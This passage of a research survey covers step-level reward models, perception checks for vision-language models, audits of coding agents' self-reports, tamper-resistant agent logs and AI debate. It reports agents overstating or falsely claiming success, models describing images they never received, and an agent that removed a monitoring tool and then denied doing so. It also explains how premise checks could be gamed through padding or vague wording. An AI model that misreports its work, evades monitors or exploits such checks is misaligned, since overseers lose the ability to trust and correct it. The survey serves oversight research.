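Other researchers keep a single PRM but give it sources. Yun and colleagues retrieved medical documents for each question and had a large language model use them to label every step. Their PRM also receives documents when it scores new reasoning. When it picked the best of 64 solutions, average accuracy on seven medical tests was 72.6 percent, against 69.5 percent for *MedS3*, an earlier medical system whose PRM learned from sampled continuations. The labeling model was also given the correct answer, so it may have marked some steps by whether they led to that answer rather than by whether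 the documents supported them.

Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) trained a process reward model (PRM) in *PRO-Step* to judge whether each step is logically valid and whether the retrieved passages support it. They used it to train a model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. Unlike the maths researchers, they kept labelling steps after an error, because a model that has searched for the wrong thing can recover with a better search. The trained model's answers matched the reference exactly 34.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.7 percent when they scored steps only by the final answers they led to. The gain is modest, and could come from a better check of logic as easily as from a better check of facts.

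An ordinary program can do some of the checking when the reasoning has a fixed format. *ProcessLight* (2026), a method for training language models to control traffic lights, uses text patterns to pick out the claims in the model's reasoning, and one stage of its reward checks them against the observed traffic. *Beyond Outcome Verification* applies fixed rules to the steps a model takes to assess the risk of bias in medical studies. This worked 6.5 percent better than rewarding only the final verdict. Guidelines in that field already specify the criteria and how to combine them, but few of an agent's investigations have such guidelines.

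A program that compares claims with a record also leaves a model less room to exploit its reward. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that a model trained directly on a PRM's scores can learn to exploit the PRM's mistakes instead of reasoning better. But a model rewarded by a simple program for every true observation could fill its report with trivial ones. *SAFE*, the verifier for answers that draw on several passages, discourages this sort of padding by also marking down steps that are irrelevant, repeat earlier ones or only announce a plan.

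Yun and colleagues' PRM and Kim and colleagues' PRM both give each step a single label. A step that misquotes a passage gets the same negative label as a step that draws a bad conclusion from an accurate quotation, so the model in training can learn to distinguish the two errors only from many examples. Researchers would have to train the same model once with single labels and once with separate scores to find out whether separate scores would help.

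## Does checking what a model sees separately from how it reasons improve step rewards?

Researchers working on vision-language models, which take images as well as text, have tried several ways to check a model's reading of its evidence separately from its reasoning.

Images suit this kind of test because the checker has the same picture as the model, and many steps only describe that picture. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) sorts the errors in such descriptions into five kinds: the wrong object, the wrong attribute (such as colour), the wrong spatial relation, the wrong count, and misread text. A checker can usually recognise these errors without following the rest of the argument.

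### Teaching a reward model to spot misreadings

*Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (Ong, Pala and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set called VL-PRM300K, built from about 290,000 solutions to questions about images. GPT-4.1 described each image before reasoning about it. o4-mini then judged the steps in order and found an incorrect step in 77 percent of the solutions. Of these errors, 86 percent were in perception and 14 percent in reasoning.

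This split probably exaggerates the share of errors that come from perception. About 199,000 of the solutions answer a single set of abstract pattern puzzles, which may be unusually hard to describe. The labelling also stopped at the first error, and the description came first, so a solution that misread the image and then reasoned badly counted only as a perception error. The labels also all came from one model. Ong and colleagues also tried labelling steps by whether sampled continuations reached the right answer, and on incorrect solutions the two methods agreed only about 20 percent of the time.

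They trained two reward models on this data, with three and seven billion parameters. They tested the models on a benchmark they built, PerceptionProcessBench, which has 1,000 correct descriptions of puzzles and 1,000 in which GPT-4.1 had made one small change to introduce an error. The reward models scored 66.8 and 70.3 F1 at telling the correct descriptions from the altered ones. Versions trained without the perception errors both scored 33.3.

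The doubled score overstates the improvement, because a model that passes every description in a balanced set gets a macro-F1 of exactly 33.3. Ong and colleagues report that the versions with that score tended to do just that. Their training had included no bad descriptions. The same models before any reward training are a fairer baseline. They scored 46.8 and 56.3, so the training added 20 points for the smaller model and 14 for the larger.

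The effect on final answers was smaller. When the full reward models picked the best of several solutions, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 3.4 to 9.5 points, depending on which model wrote the solutions. Leaving the perception errors out of training reduced accuracy by 0.5 to 3.1 points. The loss was greatest for solutions written by the smaller models, which probably misread images more often.

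Leaving those errors out also removed about two thirds of the training solutions. Having less data probably doesn't explain the loss, because a balanced subset with about half the data worked about as well as the full set. But the set without those errors had few errors of any kind for the model to learn from.

So a reward model that has to catch misreadings needs examples of them. This doesn't show that it should score perception and reasoning separately, because these reward models used the same plus or minus labels for both kinds of step. They were also 2 to 3 points better at choosing solutions when they scored each one in a single pass than when Ong and colleagues averaged the scores of its steps. In REVEAL, by contrast, combining step verdicts worked better than a single verdict.

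### Checking declared premises against the image

Suppose a question shows a solid made of a cylinder with a cone on top and asks for its volume. A solver says the solid has a hole through the middle and subtracts the hole's volume without an arithmetic mistake, but there is no hole. *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows an earlier reward model, VisualPRM, giving a good score to a step that assumed a "cylindrical hole" that didn't exist.

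Their remedy, Explicit Visual Premise Verification (EVPV), checks the premises and the steps separately:

1. The solver writes its solution in steps. Beside each step it declares the fact about the image that the step relies on, or declares that there is none.
2. A second model, the extractor, reads the image once and lists the facts that matter for the question: numbers, relations such as "parallel", and how the parts fit together. It attaches a confidence to each.
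3. A program compares every declared premise with this list and gives it a support score *p* between 0 and 1.
4. The program combines the *M* support scores into one reliability score *r* for the whole solution, using their geometric mean: *r* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*M*). It adds a tiny constant, one millionth, to each score so that a single zero doesn't make *r* exactly zero.
5. A judge gives each step a reward between −1 and 1. If the step relies on the image, the program multiplies its reward by a gate, 1/(1 + e^(−β(*r* − τ))). Other steps keep their full reward.

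The threshold τ is the reliability at which the gate halves a reward, and the sharpness β controls how abruptly the gate opens around that point. Wang and colleagues set τ to 0.5 and β to 10.

Suppose a solution has four premises with support scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05. Their geometric mean *r*, the fourth root of their product, is about 0.44. The gate is then about 0.35, which reduces a reward of 0.8 for an image-based step to about 0.28. With an ordinary average, *r* would be 0.69 and the reward would fall only to 0.69. The geometric mean is much harsher because one false premise can ruin a solution, however many others are true.

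In practice, a clearly stated premise that matches nothing on the list gets 0, not 0.05. In that case *r* falls to about 0.03 and the reward to less than 0.01.

The gate moves rewards towards zero, not −1, so it weakens negative scores as well as positive ones. For example, if the judge gives an image-based step −0.8, an *r* of 0.44 turns this into −0.28. This makes sense if a failed match means that nobody knows whether the step is right, but less sense if the premise is plainly false.

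### How much of the gain comes from the gate?

Wang and colleagues tested EVPV on VisualProcessBench, a set of solutions to problems with images in which people have labelled each step. They attached it to six existing models acting as judges. The scores are macro-F1, and the last column gives the change on whichever of the five subsets came out worst:

| Judge | Alone | With EVPV | Change | Worst subset |
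|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.6 | 54.3 | +0.7 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 58.2 | 59.3 | +1.0 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.1 | 68.6 | +1.5 | +0.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision | 62.8 | 64.9 | +2.1 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.2 | 60.0 | +2.8 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.5 | 65.5 | +6.9 | +2.8 |

Every judge improved overall, though two got worse on some subsets. But the judges with EVPV also received the extractor's list of facts, which could have helped them even without reward gating.

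The list may explain most of the improvement. If a judge's verdict on a step depends only on whether the reward is above zero, the gate can't change the verdict, because it multiplies the reward by a positive number, which never changes the sign. The scores of Wang and colleagues' verifier did change slightly as they varied τ, which is hard to explain if the cut-off is zero. But none of their 27 other variants turns off only the gate, so its contribution to these scores is unknown.

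The variants do show that the list of facts matters. The full system, which uses a seven-billion-parameter judge that Wang and colleagues trained themselves, scored 67.5. Replacing the structured list with an ordinary caption reduced the score to 63.4, and removing the facts altogether reduced it to 62.1. Shuffling the facts so that values no longer matched their labels reduced it to 59.8, so scrambled facts are apparently worse for the judge than none.

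In another test, they altered a growing share of the fields in the list at random. The judges' scores fell steadily as the share grew, although a few errors did little harm. This is good evidence that the system uses the facts and doesn't just benefit from a longer prompt.

However, the list can't replace the image. The score fell to 54.9 when the judge had the list without the image. An overseer who gives a text-only judge a summary of the evidence should expect a similar problem, because the summary leaves out whatever its author didn't think to include.

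The gate can matter more when a system has to choose among several solutions, because then the size of each reward counts as well as its sign. Wang and colleagues had each solver model write eight solutions to each problem and picked the one with the highest combined score. With the largest solver, this raised accuracy from 45.4 percent for a single attempt to 55.2 percent, while picking with VisualPRM raised it to 50.7 percent. With the smallest solver, the two reward models led to nearly the same accuracy, 41.7 and 41.4 percent. The reward models were trained differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect either.

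EVPV also takes little compute because its extractor reads each image once, however many solutions and steps there are to check. A rival method calls a tool to look at the image again for about one step in five. For eight solutions of ten steps each, that would mean about 17 extra looks at the image, compared with EVPV's single reading.

### Where the premise check goes wrong

The extractor's list is another model's description of the image, not strictly a record of it. When people compared 534 of these lists with the images, they found that about 18 percent of the extracted facts were wrong or unsupported. For relations, such as which lines are perpendicular, the figure was 26 percent. A correct premise from the solver can therefore fail the check because the extractor misread the image.

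The solver also chooses which premises to declare. In an audit of 1,780 steps, solvers declared no visual premise for 5.9 percent of the steps that needed one. The rate was 10.6 percent for the smallest solver and 1.2 percent for the largest. These rates are low, but the audit only checked whether a step declared any premise, so a step that relied on three facts and declared one of them would pass.

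Even a declared premise's score can depend more on its wording than on its truth. For claims about how a figure is built, the matching program counts shared words. Suppose a solution invents a cylindrical hole in a solid, and the extractor lists the solid's parts as "cylinder" and "cone", with a confidence of 0.94. A premise that mentions only "a cylindrical hole" shares no words with this list, so it scores 0 and almost wipes out the reward. If the premise instead lists the parts as "cylinder", "cone" and "cylindrical hole", half of the distinct words match, so it scores 0.47. If the solution's other three premises each score 0.9, *r* is then about 0.77, and a reward of 0.8 falls only to 0.75.

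True premises can also dilute the effect of a false one. If one premise gets 0 and all the rest get 0.9, a reward of 0.8 falls to less than 0.01 with four premises, but only to about 0.31 with 20 and about 0.64 with 40. A vague premise that the program can't classify gets 0.5, while a precise premise that matches nothing gets 0. Wang and colleagues only prompted their solver, so it had no incentive to add true premises or be vague, but training a solver on these scores would create one.

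They acknowledge another weakness, which is that *r* applies to the whole solution. If the solver reads three lengths correctly and then invents a hole, the steps that use those lengths lose their rewards too. This may be acceptable for rejecting a solution, but in training it would teach a model that the correct steps were wrong. Scoring each step by its own premises and those of the steps it builds on would avoid the problem.

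The check also doesn't always separate perception from inference. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a quadrilateral has AD equal to BC, and the solver concludes that AB equals AC. This is a bad inference from a correct reading, but EVPV treats it as an unsupported visual premise and reduces the reward. The step deserves the lower reward, but someone who used these scores to diagnose the solver would wrongly conclude that it needed better visual perception.

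### Penalising misreadings during training

Other researchers have used perception checks to train the solver. In *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a checker, Perceval, that compares each claim about an image with the image and returns the exact words that are wrong.

In the usual form of this training, the model writes several answers to a question, and each answer gets an *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse it did than the group's average. Every word in the answer gets the same advantage. Perceval lowers it only for the false words, by a fraction α of its size. If α is 0.1, false words get 0.9 in an answer with an advantage of 1, and −1.1 in an answer with an advantage of −1. A false description in a successful answer therefore still gets a positive signal, but a slightly weaker one.

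The small penalty worked better than a large one. On a test with questions about small objects in large pictures, a three-billion-parameter model scored 80.1 with ordinary training, 83.3 with the penalty weight α at 0.1, and 78.5 with α at 0.3. The researchers attribute the drop to the checker marking whole phrases, which means a large penalty also punishes harmless words such as "the".

They applied the penalty only to questions about perception, but scores on one set of maths problems with diagrams also rose, from 23.4 to 26.3 for the smaller model and from 28.0 to 30.9 for a larger one. Some of the models' apparent maths errors may have been misread diagrams, which would explain the gains. However, the larger model did slightly worse on questions about charts.

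*PaLMR* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter rule. A judge compares the model's reasoning with a reference answer, using a description of the image that Gemini wrote. If the judge doesn't find the model's reasoning more faithful than the reference, the whole answer gets no reward, even if it is correct. On a benchmark of visual illusions and hallucinations, this raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score to 70.9, from 66.7 with ordinary training.

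With a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the advantage on that benchmark disappeared, at 75.2 against 75.3. The reference answers came from an older, weaker model. The newer model nearly always beat them, so the check stopped distinguishing its good descriptions from its bad ones. Any fixed reference could fail this way as models improve. Checks against the image avoid this problem, but they need a checker that interprets images at least as well as the model it checks.

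A step reward can also help without separating the two kinds of error. *StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, 2026) compares the result of each step with results from a reference solution to the same problem, and counts the matches only if the final answer is right. It treats mismatches the same way whether they came from a misreading or a bad deduction. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.0 points over models that had none of this training, so part of the gain may come from ordinary rewards for right answers. None of the perception-based studies compared separate scores with a combined step score on the same solver and data, so their gains could also have other causes.

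A perception check also can't catch a model that reads an image correctly and then ignores what it read. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) distinguishes this "process failure" from a "perceptual failure", in which the model never picks up the relevant evidence.

### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

The simplest perception check is whether the model had an image to see. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts. OpenAI classed its older model o3's answers as deceptive 87 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5's reasoning version. It had trained the newer model on tasks with missing inputs or broken tools and rewarded it for reporting that it couldn't complete them.

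Later results were less encouraging. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions about missing images in 20 categories. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60 percent of the time. When the researchers added instructions common in evaluations, most models did so 90 to 100 percent of the time. This test and the missing-chart test used different questions and definitions, so their figures don't contradict each other, but they suggest a low rate on missing charts may not carry over to other kinds of image. All of these models have since been superseded.

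A model can answer questions about an image correctly without using the image. Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were removed. They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it used patterns in the wording to beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. A judge who rewarded correct answers with plausible reasoning would have rewarded this model for describing X-rays it could not see.

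A program can easily check whether a user attached an image, but it's harder to tell whether the model used it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that the output alone doesn't show this, so it compares a model's answers with and without the image. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have ignored the image, or it may have used the image and found what the question had led it to expect. The comparison is therefore more useful for raising suspicion than for settling a single case.

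Training can remove the most obvious failures. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a method that eliminated confident answers about blank images, though it also made models refuse to answer some questions about valid ones. Most of the remaining errors involved real images of the right kind but not the ones the question was about, such as another patient's scan. The engineer's agent could make the same mistake by opening the log from the wrong night. Every line it quoted would match a real log, so she would have to check which file it opened as well as what it said the file contained.

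## What do AI agents get wrong when they report on their own work?

An agent can quote a log correctly and still mislead the engineer if it opened the log from the wrong night. Coding agents make similar mistakes when they report on finished work, but developers more often catch them overstating real results, such as by claiming more than a passed test established.

Yang and colleagues, whose study is also the source of the npm case, examined reports in SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents working on public code.

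### Claims that agents took back

They began with 1,221 passages that Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, had marked as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept a claim only if the user had challenged it and the agent had then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. This left 395 claims. For 56 of them, the records didn't settle what state the work had been in. Yang and colleagues sorted the other 339 into four categories, which overlap slightly:

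| Kind of error | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported observation | 45 | 13.3% | Reporting 14 pending to-do files when there were 10 |
| Evidence credited to the wrong source, object or version | 28 | 8.3% | Reporting a fix as part of a code change that had merged an hour before the fix existed |
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | Reporting "Done" after sending the work to the wrong repository |
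| Faulty technical explanation | 42 | 12.4% | Presenting a suspicion as the established cause of silent audio |

One of the misreported observations came from an agent that had run Biome, a program that checks code for errors and untidy formatting. The agent kept only the lines of output containing "Checked", which left one line that gave the number of files checked and ended with "No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean," but the remaining line showed only that a check had run. Biome can print it even when it has found problems, and a later check found a formatting error.

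In another case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy, but the health check was for an older version of the code. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new version had not yet started. The agent's observation was true, but it applied to the old version, not the new one.

Overstated success took three forms, which overlap slightly. In 110 claims, the agent reported that the work was complete when some required part was missing. In 71, the program didn't behave as promised under some condition, for example because it returned early and skipped a step that a new filter depended on. In 56, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program that would normally load it. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and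 the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung when the user tried it.

Whether these errors are observational or inferential depends on which record the claim is checked against. Relative to the agent's own records, "Done" is an inference, because it assumes that the tests cover everything the user asked for and that the work reached the right place. Relative to the page showing the requested code change, "Done" was a false observational claim, because the user could see just by looking there that the change still had conflicts. An overseer can often check an inference about finished work by fetching one more record, without judging the agent's reasoning. The early return is harder to check, because someone has to trace the code or think of the condition and test it.

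Causal explanations like "the deployment caused them" made up only 25 of the 339 claims. In the audio case, a second agent had suggested that one component might not be receiving any sound, and the final report stated as fact that the component carried no audio. Nobody had isolated that component as the cause. A later workaround restored the sound, but it bypassed several components at once, so it didn't show whether that one was at fault.

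### How often reports contain such claims

The admitted cases can't show how common the problem is, so Yang and colleagues also drew 500 other sessions at random and took one report from each where they could. Of the 435 reports about work the agent had done, 162 (37.24 percent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those 162 contained more than one.

The 37 percent figure may include reports that contain no lies or even false statements, because a claim also counts as unfaithful if it goes beyond the agent's records. For example, an agent that says without grounds that its fix works may turn out to be right.

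The true share could be higher, because a report counted as free of unfaithful claims if its only doubtful claims were ones the annotators couldn't resolve. It could also differ in other settings, because these developers had chosen to log their sessions and worked on public projects, and sessions whose results they abandoned may have left no logs.

Yang and colleagues then measured how well FaithDetector, which flagged the npm claim, finds unfaithful claims. It picks out the checkable claims in a report, compares each with the agent's earlier actions and tool outputs, and gives its evidence. The baseline used the same model, GPT-6 Astra, and the same records, but it had no list of error patterns and was only asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" Neither was given the user's later messages.

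FaithDetector scored 93.06 macro-F1, against 80.42 for the baseline. The published rates imply the following counts for the 2,356 claims in the comparison, of which 484 were unfaithful:

| Method | Unfaithful claims caught | Unfaithful claims missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 63 | 42 |
| Baseline | 289 | 195 | 78 |

The detector was better on both kinds of mistake, so it wasn't just stricter. But the test compared two complete procedures, so it can't show which difference between them mattered. The error patterns may have helped. The instruction to go through the claims one at a time may also have helped, since asking for "any" unfaithful claims may turn up only the most obvious ones. Yang and colleagues also warn that their annotations could share errors with the detector, which would inflate its score.

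### Why are there so few false observations?

In the studies of question answering and vision by Jacovi, Ong and their colleagues, unsupported facts and misread images were more common than bad inferences. Misreported observations made up only 13.3 percent of the claims that coding agents took back.

Even this small share includes some overreach. Nearly half of the misreported observations concern the outcome of a check. In the "All clean" example, the agent read too much into a real line of output.

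Part of the explanation is probably how the evidence reaches the model. The models in Jacovi and colleagues' data answered from memory, and a vision model has to interpret an image. A coding agent gets its test results as text, and current models can easily copy a number from text.

The reports also serve a different purpose from an answer to a factual question, such as which of two states has more people. Someone who hands over a programming task wants to know whether it's finished, and no single tool output can establish that. The agent has to combine a handful of results into a general claim about code that may run under thousands of conditions. An honest agent could avoid the error by naming the test it ran and what remains to be tested, but the report would be less satisfying.

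Yang and colleagues discuss a hypothesis from Tang's team that current training rewards favour correct code and completion-oriented answers over accurate reporting, which is harder to measure. They leave testing it to future work.

The contrast could also arise because users notice some errors more than others. A developer who tries a feature and finds it broken will complain, but she is much less likely to check the agent's count of to-do files. If a fix works, she has little reason to question the agent's explanation of what was wrong. There were 235 claims of overstated success and 45 misreported observations, so if users challenged overstated success about five times as readily as misreported observations, the two errors could be equally common in the agents' reports.

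This seems quite possible, and the random sample doesn't rule it out, because the breakdown by category covers only the admitted claims. The trend that Tang and colleagues found has the same limitation. Inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the problems they counted in 20,574 sessions, but they counted a problem only when the developer pushed back. The overall rate of problems was also falling, so the growing share doesn't necessarily mean that inaccurate reports became more common.

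### False reports that no user had to notice

Two studies avoid this difficulty by comparing agents' claims with the state of a test environment or with other records.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied what he calls false success, where an agent reports that it has completed a task but the environment shows that it hasn't. One set of tests simulates customer service. In a typical failure, an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated her booking and refunded her card, but the database shows neither change.

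In the airline and retail tests, agents falsely claimed success in 45 to 48 percent of failed attempts. Most attempts succeeded, so these false claims occurred in about 6 percent of all 9,876 conversations. In a second set of tests, agents wrote code to carry out tasks in apps for email, shopping and payments, then entered "success" or "fail" in a database. When they failed and entered a verdict, it was "success" 75.8 percent of the time. That figure comes from models of around 2024 and excludes agent designs that never reported failure.

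In the telecom customer-service tests, where the simulated customer could independently check the state of the system, agents falsely claimed success in only 3 percent of failures. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can check, but this is one type of task with 15 such cases, and it may differ from the others in other ways.

Advani also asked five language models to judge whether the customer-service agents had succeeded. Even with the full task specification, all five scored below 0.65 at distinguishing false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They were more likely to judge that an agent had finished if it used phrases such as "successfully", whether or not it had. A simple program that learned from word frequencies scored 0.83. If an overseer could review only a tenth of the conversations, those picked by the program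 would include 72 percent of the false successes, while those picked by the best judge would include 13 percent.

The judges are older than GPT-6 Astra, and a current model might do better. The simple program also has a weakness, because it learned how false reports of success usually sound. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, the verdicts of both the program and the judges flipped in roughly 20 to 25 percent of cases. An agent could also learn to change its style during training. For important decisions, Advani recommends comparing the agent's claims directly with the state of the system.

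In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build and improve other agents. They then compared the builders' final reports with records of what the builders had done, and counted a report as unsupported only if the records contradicted it. This was true of 6 of 42 reports on building a new agent and 3 of 19 on improving an existing one.

In all nine of those reports, the agent claimed to have finished the work, as it did in 40 of the 61 reports. In the other 21, the agent admitted partial completion or failure, and none of those reports was contradicted. If contradictions were unrelated to claims of completion, all nine would fall among those 40 less than 2 percent of the time. An overseer with little time should therefore start with reports of success. This doesn't prove that agents were more careful when they admitted failure, because those reports may contain fewer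 claims that a record could contradict.

These builders' errors look different from those in the admitted cases. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program had produced the required output on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run, so it had attributed one version's results to another. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported a plainly false observation. It said that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although its own record showed one of them scoring 36 and 22.

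The difference may come from how the studies count errors. Requiring a contradiction with the record will tend to pick out false statements about what happened, because the record can contradict those outright, while relying on user complaints will tend to pick out features that don't work. Overstated success is clearly common, since Advani found so much of it without relying on complaints. But none of these studies gives a trustworthy ratio of false observations to overstated conclusions.

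False observations can also matter a lot even when they are rare. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed a monitoring tool from a program and then falsely told the user that it hadn't, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Such a denial involves no inference. Anyone who compares the program before and after the change can refute it, as long as the agent can't alter the evidence.

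### Logs that the agent can't edit

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, a proposal from two engineers at Oracle, describes one way to keep such evidence. At each step, the agent fills in separate fields for its intent, its observation and its inference, and lists the tools it used. Meanwhile, three other programs keep their own logs:

- A wrapper around the agent's tools saves every request and response.
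- A second program records every command that the agent types into the shell, just before the command runs.
- A third watches the agent's working folders and records which files it creates, changes or deletes.

The agent can read these logs but can't change them. When it finishes, another program, the reconciler, compares its account with the logs. The agent may have invented a tool call that appears only in its account, and may have left out one that appears only in the logs. For calls that appear in both, the reconciler compares the tool's name and the inputs. In one example, an agent reported searching the Montreal region when its request was for Ashburn. The reconciler then gives the whole session a fidelity score between 0 and 1.

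The paper outlines how to evaluate the method but has no results yet. Still, the design is a sensible way to check what an agent did, since it doesn't depend on the agent's honesty or on a judge's impression of its prose. An overseer would also have to compare the agent's closing message with the logs to catch a false denial in it, because the reconciler checks only the steps the agent recorded.

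Checking an agent's report against the logs can't show whether the agent understood what it saw. In the "All clean" case, the agent ran the command it reported and received the output it quoted, so the reconciler would find nothing wrong. Catching the mistake requires knowing what Biome's summary line means.

The separate fields help less with this than their names suggest, because the paper defines an observation as what the agent concluded from a tool's result in context. In its database example, the agent writes in the observation field that a listener (the process that accepts connections) is down on the third node and that this directly explains the connection failures. An overseer can compare the first claim with the tool's output, but the second is an inference. The reconciler checks neither, and the paper acknowledges that all three fields remain the agent's own framing. An overseer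 who accepted everything under "observation" after a successful match would therefore accept unchecked conclusions.

The intent field has a similar problem, since an agent may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its choice. Overseers can check part of this against the logs. For instance, if an agent says it was trying to rule out a network-address problem, the logs can show whether it ever looked up an address, but not why it did so.

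A match also doesn't establish that the evidence concerns the right thing. In the "deployed and healthy" case, the health check ran and passed. The log contained the version number that would have exposed the mistake, but a program that only matches tool calls would not compare that number with the version of the fix. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends tying every test verdict to the exact version of the work, the test and the environment. A simple program could then reject a verdict that belongs to another version, which would catch both the outdated health result and GPT-5.6 Sol's claim about a file it had never run.

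A tool's own record may also cover less than it seems to. In a test by Wang and colleagues, an agent built by one of the coding agents reported that it had applied a change to a set of files exactly once, but the environment had recorded no local changes. A "completed" entry in the agent's action log didn't show that the files had changed. In 13 of the 33 deliveries of this type, each tested on six cases, the agent made at least one runtime claim that the records contradicted.

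Finally, the logs cover only the activity that someone thought to monitor. If an agent runs a script that contacts another server directly, the command log will show that the script ran but not necessarily what it sent. An overseer can conclude from a missing entry that something didn't happen only if the log would have recorded it.

### Letting the decision set the depth of checking

Even with perfect logs, an overseer has more claims than she can examine closely. Yang and colleagues argue that how closely she checks should depend on the decision the report supports. In one of their cases, an agent compared two directories and got a count wrong, but the comparison was still usable. In another, the agent reported that its new fix was "already on that PR". A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change that others can review and merge. This one had been merged more than an hour before the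 agent created the fix, so anyone who relied on the report would have believed that the merged code contained it. Both claims are easy to check, but only the second could lead someone to release software without the fix.

A check is worth making when the harm it can be expected to prevent outweighs the time and effort it takes. In the detector test, about one in five claims was unfaithful. If that rate applies to the claim in question and a check always finds the error, the check is worth making when an undetected error would be more than about five times as bad as the effort of checking. A minute spent confirming which version is running is easily justified if the alternative is an hour with a faulty service, but a minute spent confirming a number that nobody will use is not.

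Errors that users catch also take time to fix. The cases that Yang and colleagues followed took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, although half took less than 6 minutes. The agent time excludes the gaps between the agent's replies and the user's next message. Some of the work, such as finishing a missing feature, would have been necessary anyway, so an earlier check wouldn't have saved all of it.

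The kind of claim still determines what the overseer should check. When an agent says it has completed a task, Yang and colleagues suggest asking which required outcomes and conditions it has established. For a test result, the overseer should check whether it came from the named version, and for a causal explanation, whether any evidence distinguishes that cause from other possible ones. The overseer should keep checking for longer when the decision is more important. The engineer might accept the count of timeouts after a single search, but want much more evidence before she undoes a deployment that fixed a security hole.

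Jarmak adds that each check should go to the simplest mechanism that can do it. A program can compare version numbers for every report with almost no effort, so people can focus on questions such as whether the tests cover what the user needs. In Jarmak's scheme, an agent's own report can only mark work as ready for checking, and the work counts as complete only when independent evidence supports it.

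One objection is that the overseer may not know which claims matter. If an agent removes a monitor and never mentions it, its report contains no claim about the removal for her to check. She can partly address this by starting from the decision she has to make instead of the report. For example, before approving a new version of a program, she can list everything the agent removed.

A claim can also become important later. The agent that reported 14 pending to-do files had also written that number into a file that tracked the state of the project. The user happened to ask how 6 had become 14, and the agent recounted and found 10. It then had to correct the file through a pull request. Agents that take over long tasks often rely on such files to learn what earlier agents did. If the user hadn't asked, the next agent might have planned its work around four tasks that didn't exist.

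## What happens in debate when quotations are checked automatically and arguments are judged?

In debate, an opposing AI system has the job of finding errors like the wrong count of to-do files, which the user found by chance. In the best-known debate experiments, the rules or a program guarantee that each piece of evidence is genuine, so the judge only has to decide what the evidence proves.

### Evidence that nobody can fake

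In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) trained a judge, a small image classifier, to recognise handwritten digits drawn in white on black. The judge saw only six or four of each digit's white pixels, chosen at random. It was right 59.4 percent of the time with six pixels and 48.2 percent with four.

Two AI debaters saw the whole image. One named the true digit and the other named a false one, and they took turns revealing white pixels until the judge had seen four or six. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits fitted those pixels better. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, but the dishonest one could choose pixels that made a 4 look like a 9. The judge's accuracy rose to 85.2 percent with four pixels and 88.9 percent with six.

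Because choosing between two digits is easier than choosing among ten, Irving and colleagues let the liar try all nine false digits on each picture, and the liar won if any of them fooled the judge. The task was still very simple, and the debaters could try out thousands of moves on the judge before each turn.

The debaters also had to name their digits before revealing any pixels. When the liar didn't have to name a digit first, accuracy was only 74.4 percent with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four, because the liar could wait to see which wrong digit the pixels would support.

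Most of the lies that still worked were claims that another digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5, for example, lacks one of the strokes of an 8. The honest debater could have exposed the lie by revealing a black pixel where that stroke should be, but the rules allowed only white pixels, so true evidence misled the judge.

Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, in which the judge decides whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. The debaters can say anything, but each can reveal only one pixel. Suppose Alice says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and Bob says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would leave some green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice then reveals. In informal games, the researchers found it extremely difficult to lie.

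An argument can end in an observation like this only if the debaters can't fake what they reveal. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads isn't useful if nobody reveals the coin.

### A story that the judge can't read

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the picture with a science-fiction story several thousand words long. Their debates worked as follows:

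1. Two AI debaters read the story. The judge sees only a question about it and two possible answers.
2. Each debater argues for one answer and puts tags around any passage it quotes.
3. A program removes punctuation and capital letters from the quotation and the story, then looks for an exact match. It labels the quotation verified if it finds one and unverified if it doesn't.
4. After three rounds, the judge reads the whole exchange, with instructions to trust only verified quotations, and picks an answer.

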